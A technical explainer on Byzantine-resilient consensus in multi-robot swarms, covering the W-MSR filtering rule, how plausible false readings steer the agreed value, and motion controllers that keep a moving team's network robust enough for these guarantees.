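The next two examples are calculated from the W-MSR rule and do not come from a published paper. Both assume that F = 1, every robot hears every other robot, and each robot gives equal weight to its own value and each value it keeps.

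### A liar that dictates the result

Two honest robots hold 0 and 10, and a liar always broadcasts 9. The robot at 0 hears 9 and 10, discards the 10, and moves to (0 + 9) / 2 = 4.5. The robot at 10 hears 0 and 9, discards the 0, and moves to 9.5. In the next round they move to 6.75 and 9.25. Each round halves their distance from 9, so after ten rounds both are within 0.01 of it.

The same happens with any constant c between 0 and 10. The honest robots move to (0 + c) / 2 and (10 + c) / 2 and then keep closing in on c. The liar chooses the result, yet W-MSR's guarantee still holds, since the robots agree and never leave the honest range. Plain averaging would also have ended at c. The filter does not help because each honest robot discards the other's value and keeps the liar's.

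A group needs at least three robots to tolerate one malicious robot, but lost messages can leave a larger group as vulnerable as a group of three. *Proximal Byzantine Consensus* (Shadmon, Spencer and Arden, 2024) describes a related method running on four replicated computers, one of them faulty. If a network fault holds back one honest value, the method selects any value the attacker proposes between the other two honest values. Lost messages can also give a malicious robot more power within the honest range in W-MSR.

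### Wild lies and plausible lies

Four honest robots hold the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. If they ran W-MSR by themselves, they would agree on the mean, 1.5. A Byzantine robot then joins them and always sends −100.

- The robots at 0, 1 and 2 each discard the −100 and the 3. They average 0, 1 and 2, and all move to 1.
- The robot at 3 hears nothing higher than its own value. It discards the −100, averages 0, 1, 2 and 3, and moves to 1.5.

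From then on, the three robots at 1 discard the fourth robot's value as too high, and the fourth comes down to join them at 1. No robot included the −100 in an average, but it still moved the result by half a unit. Each robot discards at most one value on either side of its own, and the −100 used up the discard on the low side. The honest 0 therefore stayed in the averages, while every robot except its owner discarded the honest 3.

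A liar can do better by repeating the lowest honest value in each round, starting with 0. The robots at 1, 2 and 3 now hear two 0s, discard one and keep the other, so they move as before. Only the robot at 0 moves differently. It keeps the liar's 0, which is not strictly below its own value, and averages 0, 0, 1 and 2 to get 0.75.

| Round | Honest values when the liar sends −100 | Honest values when the liar repeats the lowest |
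|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1.5 | 0.75, 1, 1, 1.5 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1.13 | 0.88, 0.92, 0.92, 1.06 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1.03 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.94 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.90 |

The plausible false reading displaces an honest value just as the extreme one does, and the lowest honest robot also includes it in its average. It is much harder to notice than a reading of −100.

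### Why no filter can cure this

The liar can produce this attack simply by starting from a false reading of 0 and then following W-MSR correctly. It hears the same values as the honest robot that really read 0, so it computes the same sequence (0, 0.75, 0.88, 0.90). In the three-robot example, an honest robot with a reading of 9 would hear one value below its own and one above, discard both in every round, and keep broadcasting 9. In each case, the liar's messages are exactly those an honest robot with that reading would send.

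The other four robots therefore cannot tell two situations apart. In one, five honest robots have read 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the correct average is 1.2. In the other, four honest robots have read 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the correct average is 1.5. The messages are the same in both, so any rule that uses only the messages must give the same answer, and in at least one of the two situations that answer is off by 0.15 or more. A better filter, a vote or a digital signature cannot remove this error.

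*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) calls this a fundamental limitation. Only the robot knows its own initial value, so an attacker that changes that value and otherwise behaves normally can affect the result undetected. The survey concludes that robots generally cannot compute any function of the true initial values perfectly under attack. To do better, they need other information, such as knowledge of which readings are possible, a second robot's measurement of the same thing, or evidence about the sender.

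### When the shift is large

The effect scales with the honest range. If the four honest robots measure temperatures of 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 degrees, the plausible lie shifts the value they agree on by 0.06 degrees, which hardly matters. If they measure 0, 100, 200 and 300 degrees, the same attack shifts it by 60 degrees.

In the collective sensing task, the range of honest estimates depends on how long the robots have been measuring. On a floor that is 25% white, the estimates of 24 honest robots would typically spread over nearly 40 percentage points after 20 independent readings each, and about 4 points after 2,000. A swarm can narrow the range a liar can exploit by measuring for longer before it starts to average. Measuring for longer does not help if the readings differ because conditions differ from place to place. Robots mapping radiation over a large site may all have perfect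 sensors and still hold very different values, and a liar can claim to have measured a clean patch.

The number of liars relative to the size of the swarm matters just as much. Suppose one robot in a fully connected swarm of 24 is a liar that sends −100, and the 23 honest robots hold the integers from 0 to 22. With F = 1, the honest robots agree on 10.5, when their mean is 11. W-MSR can also tolerate eleven malicious robots in a swarm like this. If eleven liars send −100 and the thirteen honest robots hold the integers from 0 to 12, then with F = 11 the honest robots agree on 0.5, which is almost at the bottom of their range and well below their mean of 6.

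In a sparse network, one liar can have as much influence over its neighbours as in a very small swarm. A robot with three neighbours and F = 1 may keep only one of their values, and if that value is false, it makes up half of the robot's next value. In a fully connected swarm of 24, a robot keeps at least 21 of the values it hears, so one false value has a weight of at most 1/22.

Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the task. *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries Using Only Local Information* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes problems in which the agreed value may lie anywhere in a reasonable set from those in which it must equal a particular function of the starting values. For a flock, any heading between those its members proposed may be acceptable. But a swarm that reports an average to rescuers needs that average, and the honest range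 may be too wide for just any value inside it to be useful.

### The limits on exact averaging

One might hope for an algorithm that computes the exact average when every robot is honest and still resists an attacker. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, prove that no such algorithm exists. They work with a more general problem, distributed optimization, in which each robot i has a private cost function fᵢ(x) and the swarm looks for the x with the lowest average cost. Robots choosing a place to meet might each have a cost that rises with the distance they must travel. If each cost is the squared distance from the robot's own reading aᵢ,

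fᵢ(x) = (x − aᵢ)²

then the best x is the average of the readings, so averaging is a special case.

In their proof, an attacker that wants the swarm to settle on some target invents a cost function whose slope at the target cancels the sum of the slopes of all the other robots' costs there. It then follows the algorithm as if this function were its own. The target is now the optimum of the costs the robots appear to have, so an algorithm that finds the exact optimum must return it. Nobody can detect the lie, because an honest robot could have had the invented function. In the averaging case, if the honest robots have readings of 0, 1, 2 and 3, a liar can make them settle on 50 by claiming a reading of 244, which brings the average of the five readings to 50.

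W-MSR avoids this result because it is not exact. Its filter introduces a bias even when every robot is honest. With F = 1, for example, five robots that hold 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3 agree on 0.9, although their average is 1.2.

The attack also relies on robots being able to claim any cost. A share of white tiles must lie between 0% and 100%, so one false report among 24 can shift an exact average by at most about 4 percentage points. *Adversarially-Robust Gossip Algorithms for Approximate Quantile and Mean Computations* (2025) uses a known range like this. Every participant repeatedly samples two others at random, clips any value outside the range to the nearest end, and adopts the average of the two. At the end, it samples another group and takes their median. The analysis shows that most participants finish close to the true average despite the adversary. A robot with a short-range radio, however,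 can sample only nearby robots, not random ones from the whole swarm.

In *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, Su and Vaidya (2015) consider a fully connected group of more than 3F members, of which up to F are Byzantine. Minimizing the honest members' average cost is impossible in general, so they minimize a weighted average of those costs instead and ask how many of the weights can be guaranteed to be positive. The most any algorithm can guarantee is the number of honest members minus F. In a swarm of 24 with seven Byzantine robots, ten of the seventeen honest robots are guaranteed a positive weight, and the other seven may have no influence on the result.

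Their first algorithm reaches this limit. All members share their complete cost functions through a Byzantine broadcast, so everyone holds the same list. For any candidate x, a member sets aside up to F of the steepest upward slopes and up to F of the steepest downward ones, then chooses an x at which the remaining slopes sum to zero. With squared-distance costs, this amounts to dropping the F lowest and F highest readings and averaging the rest. In the swarm of 24, each of the ten surviving robots has a weight of at least 1/20. Everyone must reliably learn everyone else's cost function, which takes far more communication than W-MSR.

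### The cost of ignoring possible liars

Sundaram and Gharesifard also calculate how far wrong a safe method may be when all the robots are honest. Let T be the largest set of robots that could all be bad under the F-local assumption. Suppose the robots in T hold b and everyone else holds a. If they are all honest, the right average is a + (b − a)|T|/n, where |T| is the number of robots in T and n the number in the swarm. But the robots in T might instead be liars that pretend to hold b. In that case every honest robot holds a, and a method that stays within the honest range must return a. It cannot tell the two cases apart, so it returns a in both, and when all are honest it is wrong by

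|b − a| × |T| / n

In a fully connected swarm, T has only F members, so with 24 robots and F = 1 the error is about 4% of the range. The error can be much larger in sparse networks. With 24 robots, one of their examples has a fully connected core of 18 and six outer robots, each connected to three core robots that no other outer robot contacts. The network is 3-robust, which is enough for W-MSR with F = 1. But each core robot hears just one outer robot, so all six outer robots could be bad without breaking the F-local assumption. If those six are honest and hold b while the core holds 0, any safe method must return 0, although the average is b/4. An operator cannot easily calculate this error in advance for an arbitrary network, because finding the size of T is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known.

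A malicious robot can even keep the swarm from settling on a fixed value. Sundaram and Gharesifard add a step to W-MSR in which each robot, after averaging, moves slightly in the direction that lowers its own cost, by an amount that shrinks over time. Under the usual robustness conditions, the honest robots come to agree and end up between the lowest and highest of their individual optima. Suppose that in a fully connected group of five, three honest robots have their optimum at 0, a fourth honest robot has its optimum at 9, and the fifth is malicious. While the malicious robot copies the three, they discard the fourth robot's value as too high, and the whole group drifts towards 0. Once the fourth robot is close to 0, the malicious robot jumps above it. The three then discard the malicious value and keep the fourth robot's, so the fourth robot's cost pulls the group upward. By alternating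 between these two behaviours, the malicious robot makes the group swing between two values forever, though the honest robots stay in agreement.

These limits no longer apply when the honest robots' information overlaps enough. In the second part of their report, Su and Vaidya (2015) show that the robots can reach the true optimum if their costs are built from a smaller set of functions with enough redundancy. Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, prove that a minimum amount of redundancy among the honest costs is necessary and sufficient for reaching the honest optimum. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) studies the same condition in peer-to-peer networks and lists swarm robotics among the applications.

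Roughly, the condition requires that the best answer stay the same when some of the honest robots are left out. Robots that each measure the direction to the same beacon could satisfy it, since any two accurate directions from suitable places locate the beacon. The condition is nearly useless for a plain average, because it holds only when all the honest readings are equal, and then there is no honest range for an attacker to steer in.

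### Positions in a plane or in space

The obvious way to agree on a meeting point is to run W-MSR separately on each of its two or three coordinates. This guarantees only that each coordinate of the result lies between the lowest and highest honest values of that coordinate. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus in Adversarial Environment* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting region a "box". It can be much larger than the convex hull of the honest positions, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For two robots the hull is a line segment, and for three that are not in a line it is a triangle.

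The three-robot example extends to two dimensions. Suppose the honest robots are at (0, 0) and (10, 10), in metres, and the liar broadcasts (0, 10). Both honest robots converge to 0 in the first coordinate and 10 in the second, so they meet at (0, 10), about 7.1 metres from the nearest point on the line between their starting positions. If that line is a corridor and (0, 10) is in a stairwell, the robots end up somewhere unsafe even though each coordinate stayed within the honest range.

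*Resilient Distributed Vector Consensus Using Centerpoint* (Abbas, Shabbir and colleagues, 2020) replaces trimming with a geometric version of the median. A centerpoint of N points in d dimensions is a point p such that any half-space containing p also contains at least N/(d + 1) of the points. In a plane, a half-space is everything on one side of a straight line, including the line. Each robot computes a centerpoint of its neighbours' positions and its own, then moves part of the way towards that point.

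If fewer than N/(d + 1) of the positions are false, the centerpoint lies in the hull of the honest ones. If it lay outside, one could draw a line with the centerpoint on one side and every honest position on the other. The centerpoint's side would then contain only false positions, fewer than the N/(d + 1) that the definition requires. Abbas and colleagues prove that the bound is also necessary to guarantee a safe point. In a plane, a robot can therefore tolerate less than a third of its neighbourhood being bad, and in space less than a quarter. The three robots above would need a fourth to withstand even one liar.

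An earlier method divided the neighbours into groups whose convex hulls overlap. The fastest known way to compute such groups works only if less than a quarter of the neighbours are faulty in a plane, or less than an eighth in space. The centerpoint method reaches its theoretical bound in two and three dimensions, but the practical algorithms fall short of it in higher dimensions. Yan and colleagues propose another method that takes a fixed amount of computation per step, however many neighbours a robot has. The robot sorts its neighbours along one coordinate at a time, computes a safe "middle point" from those at each end of the list, and moves to the average of the two middle points and its own position. It needs at least (d + 1)F + 1 neighbours, or four in a plane with F = 1.

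If too many neighbours are bad, a centerpoint can lie arbitrarily far from the honest positions. Abbas, Shabbir and colleagues (2020), in *Interplay Between Resilience and Accuracy in Resilient Vector Consensus in Multi-Agent Networks*, therefore suggest accepting a somewhat larger region to tolerate more bad neighbours. In their example, two of seven fully connected robots in three-dimensional space are bad, but staying in the hull would require at least nine robots in each neighbourhood. They treat the first two coordinates as a position in a plane, for which seven robots are enough, and handle the third separately. The honest robots may then leave their hull but stay within a bounded region. Treating every coordinate separately enlarges the region further, to the box, but lets a robot tolerate nearly half of its neighbours being bad instead of a third or a quarter.

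None of these methods prevents steering inside the hull. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization against Agent-Based and Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2025) also aims for agreement inside the hull, and considers attackers that block communication as well as attackers that lie. *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* (2026) addresses a different weakness, the need to choose F in advance. Neither aim gives the honest robots a way to check a plausible first reading.

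### Recovering the average by checking the arithmetic

In *Resilient Average Consensus*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2022) try to recover the exact average by detecting false updates and undoing their effect. With each new value, a robot also sends the values it heard from its neighbours in the previous round. Each neighbour checks that the value it sent in that round is quoted correctly. It also recomputes the sender's update from the quoted values and compares the result with the value the sender claims. Any mismatch shows how large the error is, so the neighbours can adjust their own values to cancel it. They cut off a robot that keeps causing errors, but can go on working with one that made a single mistake.

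Zheng and colleagues prove that the remaining robots converge to the exact average of their starting values. When links fail at random, a second version of the algorithm reaches that average in expectation, so a single run may end above or below it.

The proof needs assumptions that W-MSR does not need. No two misbehaving robots may be neighbours, since a misbehaving robot would not report a neighbour that misquoted it. In a fully connected swarm, this allows only one misbehaving robot. A malicious robot must send the same message to everyone and cannot add invented neighbours to its list. The robots that remain after any exclusions must still form a connected network, and they must know the weights their neighbours use.

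Both checks test a robot's arithmetic but not its first reading. A liar that claims 0 at the start and then follows the rules therefore passes, and honest robots at 0, 1, 2 and 3 agree with it on 1.2. That is closer to the honest mean of 1.5 than the 0.9 that W-MSR reaches against the same liar. But if the liar starts at −100 instead, the exact average is −18.8, whereas W-MSR kept the agreement at 1 even when the liar sent −100 in every round. Checking the arithmetic protects better than trimming against robots that miscalculate or tamper with updates, but worse against absurd readings.

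*Average consensus with resilience and privacy guarantees without losing accuracy* (2025) presents a method in which participants add controlled noise to hide their individual values, while still detecting malicious activity and reaching an accurate average. Hiding the values makes no difference when a robot lies about its first reading, because no other participant could have checked that reading anyway.

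### Narrower definitions of a valid result

Shadmon and colleagues look for more than a value in the honest range, because that range gives an attacker more influence when the honest values are noisier. They estimate the most probable true value, along with an interval that contains the true value with a stated confidence. With up to F bad participants, their method considers every group of 2F + 1 reported values, a majority of which must be honest. For each group, it calculates how likely each possible true value would be if all the reports in the group were honest. It then picks the group that gives the sharpest peak and takes the value at that peak. The values in this group are close together, so it can include a false report only if that report is about as close to the honest values as they are to one another.

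In simulations with one to four Byzantine participants and noise of 2% to 12%, this method reduced the median error by 31% to 78% under the strongest attack defined in the paper, compared with a method that only guarantees a result in the honest hull. Without an attack, the average reduction was 56% to 65%. The method needs at least 4F + 1 participants instead of 3F + 1. It also assumes that participants perform the same computation on nearly the same data, with noise that follows a bell curve. These assumptions are natural for the replicated computers modelled in the simulations. But robots that have each seen a different part of a patchy floor may have good reason to disagree, and the method could then discard values from those that saw something unusual.

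Other researchers measure the bias directly, as the distance between the value the robots reach and the value they would have reached with no attacker. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) derives an upper limit on this distance for robots that have separate evidence about which neighbours to trust, such as features of a radio signal. It assumes that malicious robots send bounded values. In this analysis, there is a trade-off between small deviation and fast convergence, which depends on how quickly one parameter of the protocol decays over time.

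*Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025) gives a probabilistic limit instead. The robots observe one another for a set period before they start averaging. The analysis adds the error from giving honest neighbours the wrong weights to the error from letting malicious values in, and bounds the chance that each error exceeds a chosen size. Neither limit carries over to W-MSR, because a W-MSR robot has no evidence about its neighbours beyond the values they send.

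## Keeping a moving team's network robust enough for W-MSR

The theorems behind W-MSR take the network as given. In a moving team, two robots usually have a link only while they are within radio range of each other, so the network changes whenever the team spreads out to search or passes through a doorway. The honest values stay in the honest range however the links change, but W-MSR guarantees agreement only if the network is robust often enough, and the algorithm does not steer the robots to ensure this.

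### Fixed formations and time windows

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and their collaborators published three approaches to this problem in 2017. In *Formations for Resilient Robot Teams*, Guerrero-Bonilla, Prorok and Kumar (2017) worked on formations that make the network robust by design. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a survey of resilience in multi-robot systems, describes such formations for any number of bad robots, as well as three-dimensional ones based on cubic lattices. It also notes that moving robots may not keep such a rigid shape. According to *Modular Robot Formation and Routing for Resilient Consensus*, these formations also require a long radio range.

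In *Resilient Consensus for Time-Varying Networks of Dynamic Agents*, Saldaña, Prorok and colleagues instead let links accumulate over time. In their algorithm, SW-MSR (the first S stands for "sliding"), each robot stores the values it has received over the last T steps. At each step, it takes the most recent value from every robot it has heard from in that window and filters them as in W-MSR.

Suppose F = 1 and an honest robot with value 10 meets three robots one after another, with values 20, 30 and 100. Under W-MSR, it discards each value as it arrives and stays at 10. Under SW-MSR, with a window that covers all three meetings, it also discards the 20 after the first meeting. After the second, it discards the 30, keeps the 20 and moves to 15. After the third, it discards the 100 and moves to (15 + 20 + 30) / 3 = 21.7.

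Saldaña and colleagues prove that the honest robots agree on a value in the honest range if the links within each window together form a (2F+1)-robust network. The F-local assumption now limits each honest robot to meeting at most F bad robots during the whole window, so a longer window adds links but may also add bad robots that count toward F. With eight honest robots, a window of three steps and weights of at least 1/4, the guaranteed reduction in the range of honest values over 35 steps is less than one part in 10²¹, though real runs should be far faster. In their simulation, robots patrol a perimeter and periodically gather in clusters, so that the links made over a whole period form a robust network. *Modular Robot Formation and Routing for Resilient Consensus* builds larger formations from groups of robots that circulate along closed curves, which reduces the radio range they need.

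Wen, Lv and colleagues (2020) found in *Sufficient and Necessary Condition for Resilient Consensus under Time-Varying Topologies* that ordinary W-MSR succeeds against F malicious robots in the whole swarm if and only if the changing network is jointly (F+1, F+1)-robust. Joint robustness is a property of the sequence of networks rather than any single network.

### Resilient flocking

In *Resilient Flocking for Mobile Robot Teams*, the third of the 2017 papers, Saulnier, Saldaña and colleagues used the robots' motion to keep the network robust. The robots in a flock run W-MSR to agree on a heading. Checking robustness directly takes too long for a moving team, so the controller tracks the algebraic connectivity λ₂, which is easy to compute. λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the network's links. It ranges from zero, when the network is in separate parts, to n, when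 all n robots hear one another.

To see how λ₂ relates to robustness, take any group of at most half the robots, count the links that leave it, and divide by the number of members. The smallest result over all such groups is the Cheeger constant h. Some member of each group must have at least the average number of outside links, so every such group has a robot with at least h outside neighbours. Of any two groups with no robot in common, at least one contains no more than half the robots. The network is therefore r-robust for some r of at least h, and a standard inequality bounds h in turn:

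r ≥ h ≥ λ₂/2

If λ₂ is greater than 4F, the network is (2F+1)-robust, which is enough for W-MSR even against Byzantine robots.

While λ₂ is below this threshold, the robots stop updating their headings and move only in the direction that raises λ₂. Above it, they resume W-MSR and combine the motion that raises λ₂ with travel along the agreed heading. Once λ₂ is well above the threshold, they only follow the heading. The flock needs at least 4F + 1 robots, because λ₂ cannot exceed the number of robots. Saulnier and colleagues tested the controller in simulation.

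The threshold can require many more links than W-MSR needs. Suppose 24 robots form a ring and each hears the three nearest robots on either side. This network is 3-robust, which is enough for F = 1, but its λ₂ is only 0.92. To bring λ₂ above 4, each robot must hear six robots on either side, which doubles the number of links from 72 to 144. If the radio range is fixed, the robots can gain links only by moving closer together, and Saldaña, Guerrero-Bonilla and Kumar note that raising λ₂ crowds them. λ₂ also depends on the whole network, so a robot that sees only its neighbours must rely on reports from other robots, and some of those reports may be false.

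### Voronoi neighbours

Exploration algorithms often assign each robot its Voronoi cell, the area closer to it than to any other robot. In *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs*, Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues (2022) link robots whose cells are adjacent and prove that, with three or more robots, the resulting network is always (2, 2)-robust. W-MSR with F = 1 can therefore withstand one malicious robot without anyone checking the network's robustness.

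The proof relies on these links dividing the formation into triangles, so that any robot's neighbours form a chain in which each is a neighbour of the next. Given two groups with no robot in common, either one group has no two members that are neighbours, or both groups contain a pair of neighbours. In the first case, each member of that group has at least two neighbours, all outside the group, so the first condition for (2, 2)-robustness holds. In the second case, some robot v outside the first group has one neighbour in the group and another outside it. Somewhere along v's chain of neighbours, a member of the group is therefore next to a non-member. That member has two neighbours outside its group, v and the non-member. By the same argument, the second group also contains such a robot, so the second condition holds.

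If robots also have direct links to their neighbours' neighbours, the network is (3, 3)-robust for five or more robots. It can then withstand two malicious robots in total, or one in each honest robot's neighbourhood. Saulnier and colleagues tested longer links numerically in random formations of 10 to 19 robots. Linking robots up to three hops apart always gave at least (4, 4)-robustness, and four hops gave (5, 5). However, 69% of the three-hop networks and 99% of the four-hop networks were complete, so these results are weak evidence about sparse swarms.

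Their tests on a long, thin formation are more informative. It has the same links as a single file of robots in which each hears the two ahead and the two behind. Each extra communication hop lets a robot hear two more in each direction. The table applies their results to 19 evenly spaced robots whose radios reach 3 metres. The lengths of the robot column are calculated from the radio range and are not part of their experiment.

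| Malicious robots tolerated | Robots to hear in each direction | Links | Longest column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 35 | 27 m |
| 2 | 4 | 66 | 13.5 m |
| 3 | 6 | 93 | 9 m |
| 4 | 8 | 116 | 6.75 m |

Tolerating a second malicious robot halves the distance the column can cover. The theorem also assumes that each robot can reach all its Voronoi neighbours, which may be far away at the edge of a scattered team.

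In one simulation, 100 stationary robots, two of them malicious, tried to agree on a parameter. With plain averaging, the honest robots neither agreed nor reached a safe value. W-MSR with F = 2 succeeded on the two-hop network, but on the basic Voronoi network one robot stayed at its initial value because it had only two neighbours and discarded both. With F = 1, which was too low, the honest robots still agreed safely on the basic network, probably because none of them had two malicious neighbours. On the two-hop network, they moved towards the value of one of the attackers. Extra links can therefore be harmful when F is too low, because they expose more honest robots to both attackers.

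Moving robots had to agree on a meeting place while one or two malicious robots proposed places farther and farther away. With plain averaging, the honest robots followed them out of the safe area. Against two attackers, the honest robots also left the safe area when they used W-MSR with F = 1, but stayed inside it with F = 2 on the two-hop network. Another simulation showed a malicious robot steering the agreed value within the range of the honest robots' values. Twenty robots in a circle, one of them malicious, agreed on 5.4 when the malicious robot broadcast 4, and on 9.5 when it broadcast 11.

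In a mapping simulation, one malicious robot claimed that part of a hallway was blocked. Under plain averaging, the others believed it and never explored the section behind the false wall. With W-MSR and F = 1, they explored the whole hallway, but one typical robot needed 26 steps to complete its map, compared with 13 to complete the false map under plain averaging. All the honest robots agreed after 36 steps. W-MSR is slower here because a robot cannot accept a report about a place until enough of its neighbours have information about that place. Several robots must therefore visit or hear about the same places, although they would explore faster if they split up.

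### Spreading out and meeting again

In *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning*, Wehbe and Williams (2022) let the robots separate to explore and then meet to share what they have learned. The probability that a radio link works depends on where the two robots are. Before the mission, the planner computes the probability that the network will be robust enough at each candidate meeting area and chooses the areas with the highest probability.

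Usually only one robot measures a given location, so there are no other readings for W-MSR to compare with that robot's. The robots therefore model the environment as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at unmeasured locations. Two of its parameters describe how much the measured quantity varies and over what distance. All the robots estimate the same two parameters, so they can run W-MSR on their estimates without sharing their raw measurements.

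Wehbe and Williams simulated teams of four to seven robots, each in 1,000 random environments with 625 locations. One or two attackers added random errors to their own measurements. With four robots and one attacker, an honest robot's average prediction error was 2.9 with W-MSR and 6.7 with linear averaging. With six robots and two attackers, the errors were 2.6 and 8.0.

The choice of meeting area mainly affected how long sharing took. Four robots that needed (2, 2)-robustness had it with probability 51% in the best area and took 1.6 rounds of communication on average, compared with 21% and 3.8 rounds in a random area. Six robots that needed (3, 3)-robustness took 3.2 rounds in the best area and 5.3 in a random one. These counts are low because the robots combined links from several rounds, as in SW-MSR. The method assumes that the planner already has a map of radio quality and that attackers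 follow their assigned paths.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a condition that must keep holding into a limit on how the robots may move. The designer chooses a function h of the robots' positions such that the condition holds whenever h is zero or more. The controller then permits only motions for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. As h approaches zero, it may fall only more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative.

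For example, suppose a robot moving directly away from a stationary one must stay within 3 metres of it. If d is the distance between them in metres, we can use h = 9 − d², with γ = 1 per second. The robot may then move away at up to 1.25 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, 0.10 metres per second at 2.9 metres, and not at all at 3 metres. At each moment the controller picks the permitted motion closest to the one the robot's task calls for, so it changes the robot's motion only when the robot comes near the limit.

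Robustness is harder to maintain than a single link because it is a whole number that changes in jumps as links break, so it has no rate of change for the controller to limit.

In *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions*, Lee and Panagou (2024) solve this problem for teams with leaders. The leaders broadcast a reference value, and the followers must adopt it even if some leaders or followers are malicious. The network is strongly r-robust with respect to the leaders if every non-empty set of followers contains a robot with at least r neighbours outside that set. If r = 2F + 1 and each honest robot has at most F malicious neighbours, W-MSR brings the honest followers to the honest leaders' value.

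A quick procedure called bootstrap percolation can check this property. It marks every leader as active, then repeatedly activates any follower with at least r active neighbours. The network is strongly r-robust if every follower becomes active. Otherwise, the followers left inactive form a set in which none has r neighbours outside the set, so the property fails.

To obtain a function with a rate of change, Lee and Panagou replace each link with a weight that falls smoothly to zero at the edge of radio range. They also replace the yes-or-no activation with a smooth curve σ. The activation of follower i after k rounds becomes

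πᵢ(k) = σ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ πⱼ(k−1) − r)

where aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between robots i and j, and leaders always have an activation of 1. The smoothed values are always lower than the real ones. If every follower's final value is at least zero, the network is therefore certain to be strongly r-robust. Subtracting a small margin from each final value gives one barrier function hᵢ per follower, and the controller combines them into

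φ = 1 − Σᵢ e^(−wᵢhᵢ)

with positive constants wᵢ. If any hᵢ were negative, its exponential alone would exceed 1 and make φ negative, so keeping φ at zero or above protects every follower. The full version also includes the rate at which each hᵢ changes, because these robots control their acceleration. Since the smoothed values are underestimates, the method needs at least r + 1 leaders, when r could be enough for strong r-robustness itself.

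### Simulations and a flight test

In the first simulation, six leaders and eight followers had a radio range of 3 metres, and one leader and one follower were malicious. The leaders had to move in different directions, which conflicted with keeping the network robust. After about four seconds, the leaders stopped spreading out and the followers gathered in the centre. The network stayed strongly 5-robust, enough for F = 2, and the honest followers adopted the honest leaders' value.

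Lee and Panagou then had 15 robots, including one malicious follower, cross two environments with obstacles while staying strongly 3-robust. The honest followers again adopted the leaders' value. To measure how much the controller restricted movement, they compared the team's exit times under it with exit times under two other controllers. One preserved a fixed set of links, and the other, published by Cavorsi, Capelli and Gil in 2022, controlled robustness through algebraic connectivity.

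| What the controller maintains | Exit time, first environment | Exit time, second environment |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of links | 47.7 s (36 of 50 runs failed) | 45.6 s (18 of 50 runs failed) |
| Algebraic connectivity | 13.5 s | 12.4 s |
| Strong r-robustness | 11.7 s | 11.8 s |

A run failed if it took 50 seconds or more, and the average times for fixed links include only successful runs. The fixed links came from random networks, so a formation designed for the obstacles might have done better. The advantage over algebraic connectivity was about 13% in the first environment and 5% in the second.

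The hardware test used eight palm-sized Crazyflie quadcopters, with four leaders, three honest followers and one malicious follower. Their assumed communication range was 2.5 metres. In three scenarios (spreading out, a narrow space and several obstacles), the team stayed strongly 3-robust and the honest followers matched the leaders. Lee and Panagou report no comparison flight without the controller. Fifteen motion-capture cameras tracked the drones and a separate computer calculated their motions, so the test supports the control method but does not show that the drones could run it themselves. The proof also assumes unlimited acceleration and does not cover the version with collision avoidance used in these experiments.

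### Counting neighbours locally

Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, remove the central computer by replacing robustness with a minimum number of neighbours. In a swarm of n robots with at most F malicious ones, W-MSR succeeds if every honest robot always has at least

F + ⌊n/2⌋

neighbours. The reason is that the smaller of any two non-overlapping groups has at most ⌊n/2⌋ members. An honest robot in that group has at most ⌊n/2⌋ − 1 neighbours inside it, so at least F + 1 outside. The number of neighbours a malicious robot has does not matter, because the convergence proof only needs an honest robot with enough outside neighbours.

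Each robot can measure its own position and its neighbours' positions. It uses these to compute its connectivity level, the sum of its link weights, and broadcasts the result. It compares both its own level and its neighbours' reported levels with the required number, because moving away could leave a neighbour with too few links. It also has to know n and F in advance.

The barrier function for the whole swarm is again 1 minus a sum of penalties, which grow when a robot is short of neighbours or two robots are too close. This function is divided among the n robots, and each robot's part is 1/n minus a share of the nearby penalties. A robot counts half of each collision penalty, since two robots share it. It counts 1/(F + ⌊n/2⌋ + 1) of each connectivity penalty, since at least that many robots (the robot the penalty applies to and its neighbours) count it. If every robot keeps its own part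 at zero or above, the function for the whole swarm also stays at zero or above.

Lee and Panagou simulated 11 robots, two of them malicious, with a range of 3 metres. Each honest robot therefore needed seven neighbours. The robots' tasks sent them in four different directions, which would have broken up the network, and the malicious robots broadcast random values between −500 and 500. The team stopped spreading out before the network broke up, and the honest robots reached consensus.

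The malicious robots could still affect how tightly the team packed. When they understated their connectivity by 2.5, the honest robots stayed closer to them and the formation became more compact. When they overstated it by 3.5, the team spread out more and one malicious robot ended up with fewer than seven neighbours. The honest robots kept enough neighbours and reached agreement in both cases. The proof covers only lies like these, which shift a robot's true connectivity by a constant amount. Like the flocking controller, it assumes that malicious robots move as instructed. Lee and Panagou argue that a robot trying to avoid detection would follow those instructions. If one left anyway, its neighbours would lose their links to it.

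The local rule also requires a very dense swarm, because each honest robot must have at least as many neighbours as half the swarm size plus F. With F = 1, that means 13 neighbours in a swarm of 24 and 51 in a swarm of 100. Any two honest robots that are not neighbours must then share a neighbour, so they must be within twice the radio range of each other. With 3-metre radios, all the honest robots must stay within 6 metres of one another, however large the swarm. This may suit a group travelling together, but adding robots cannot extend the area it covers.

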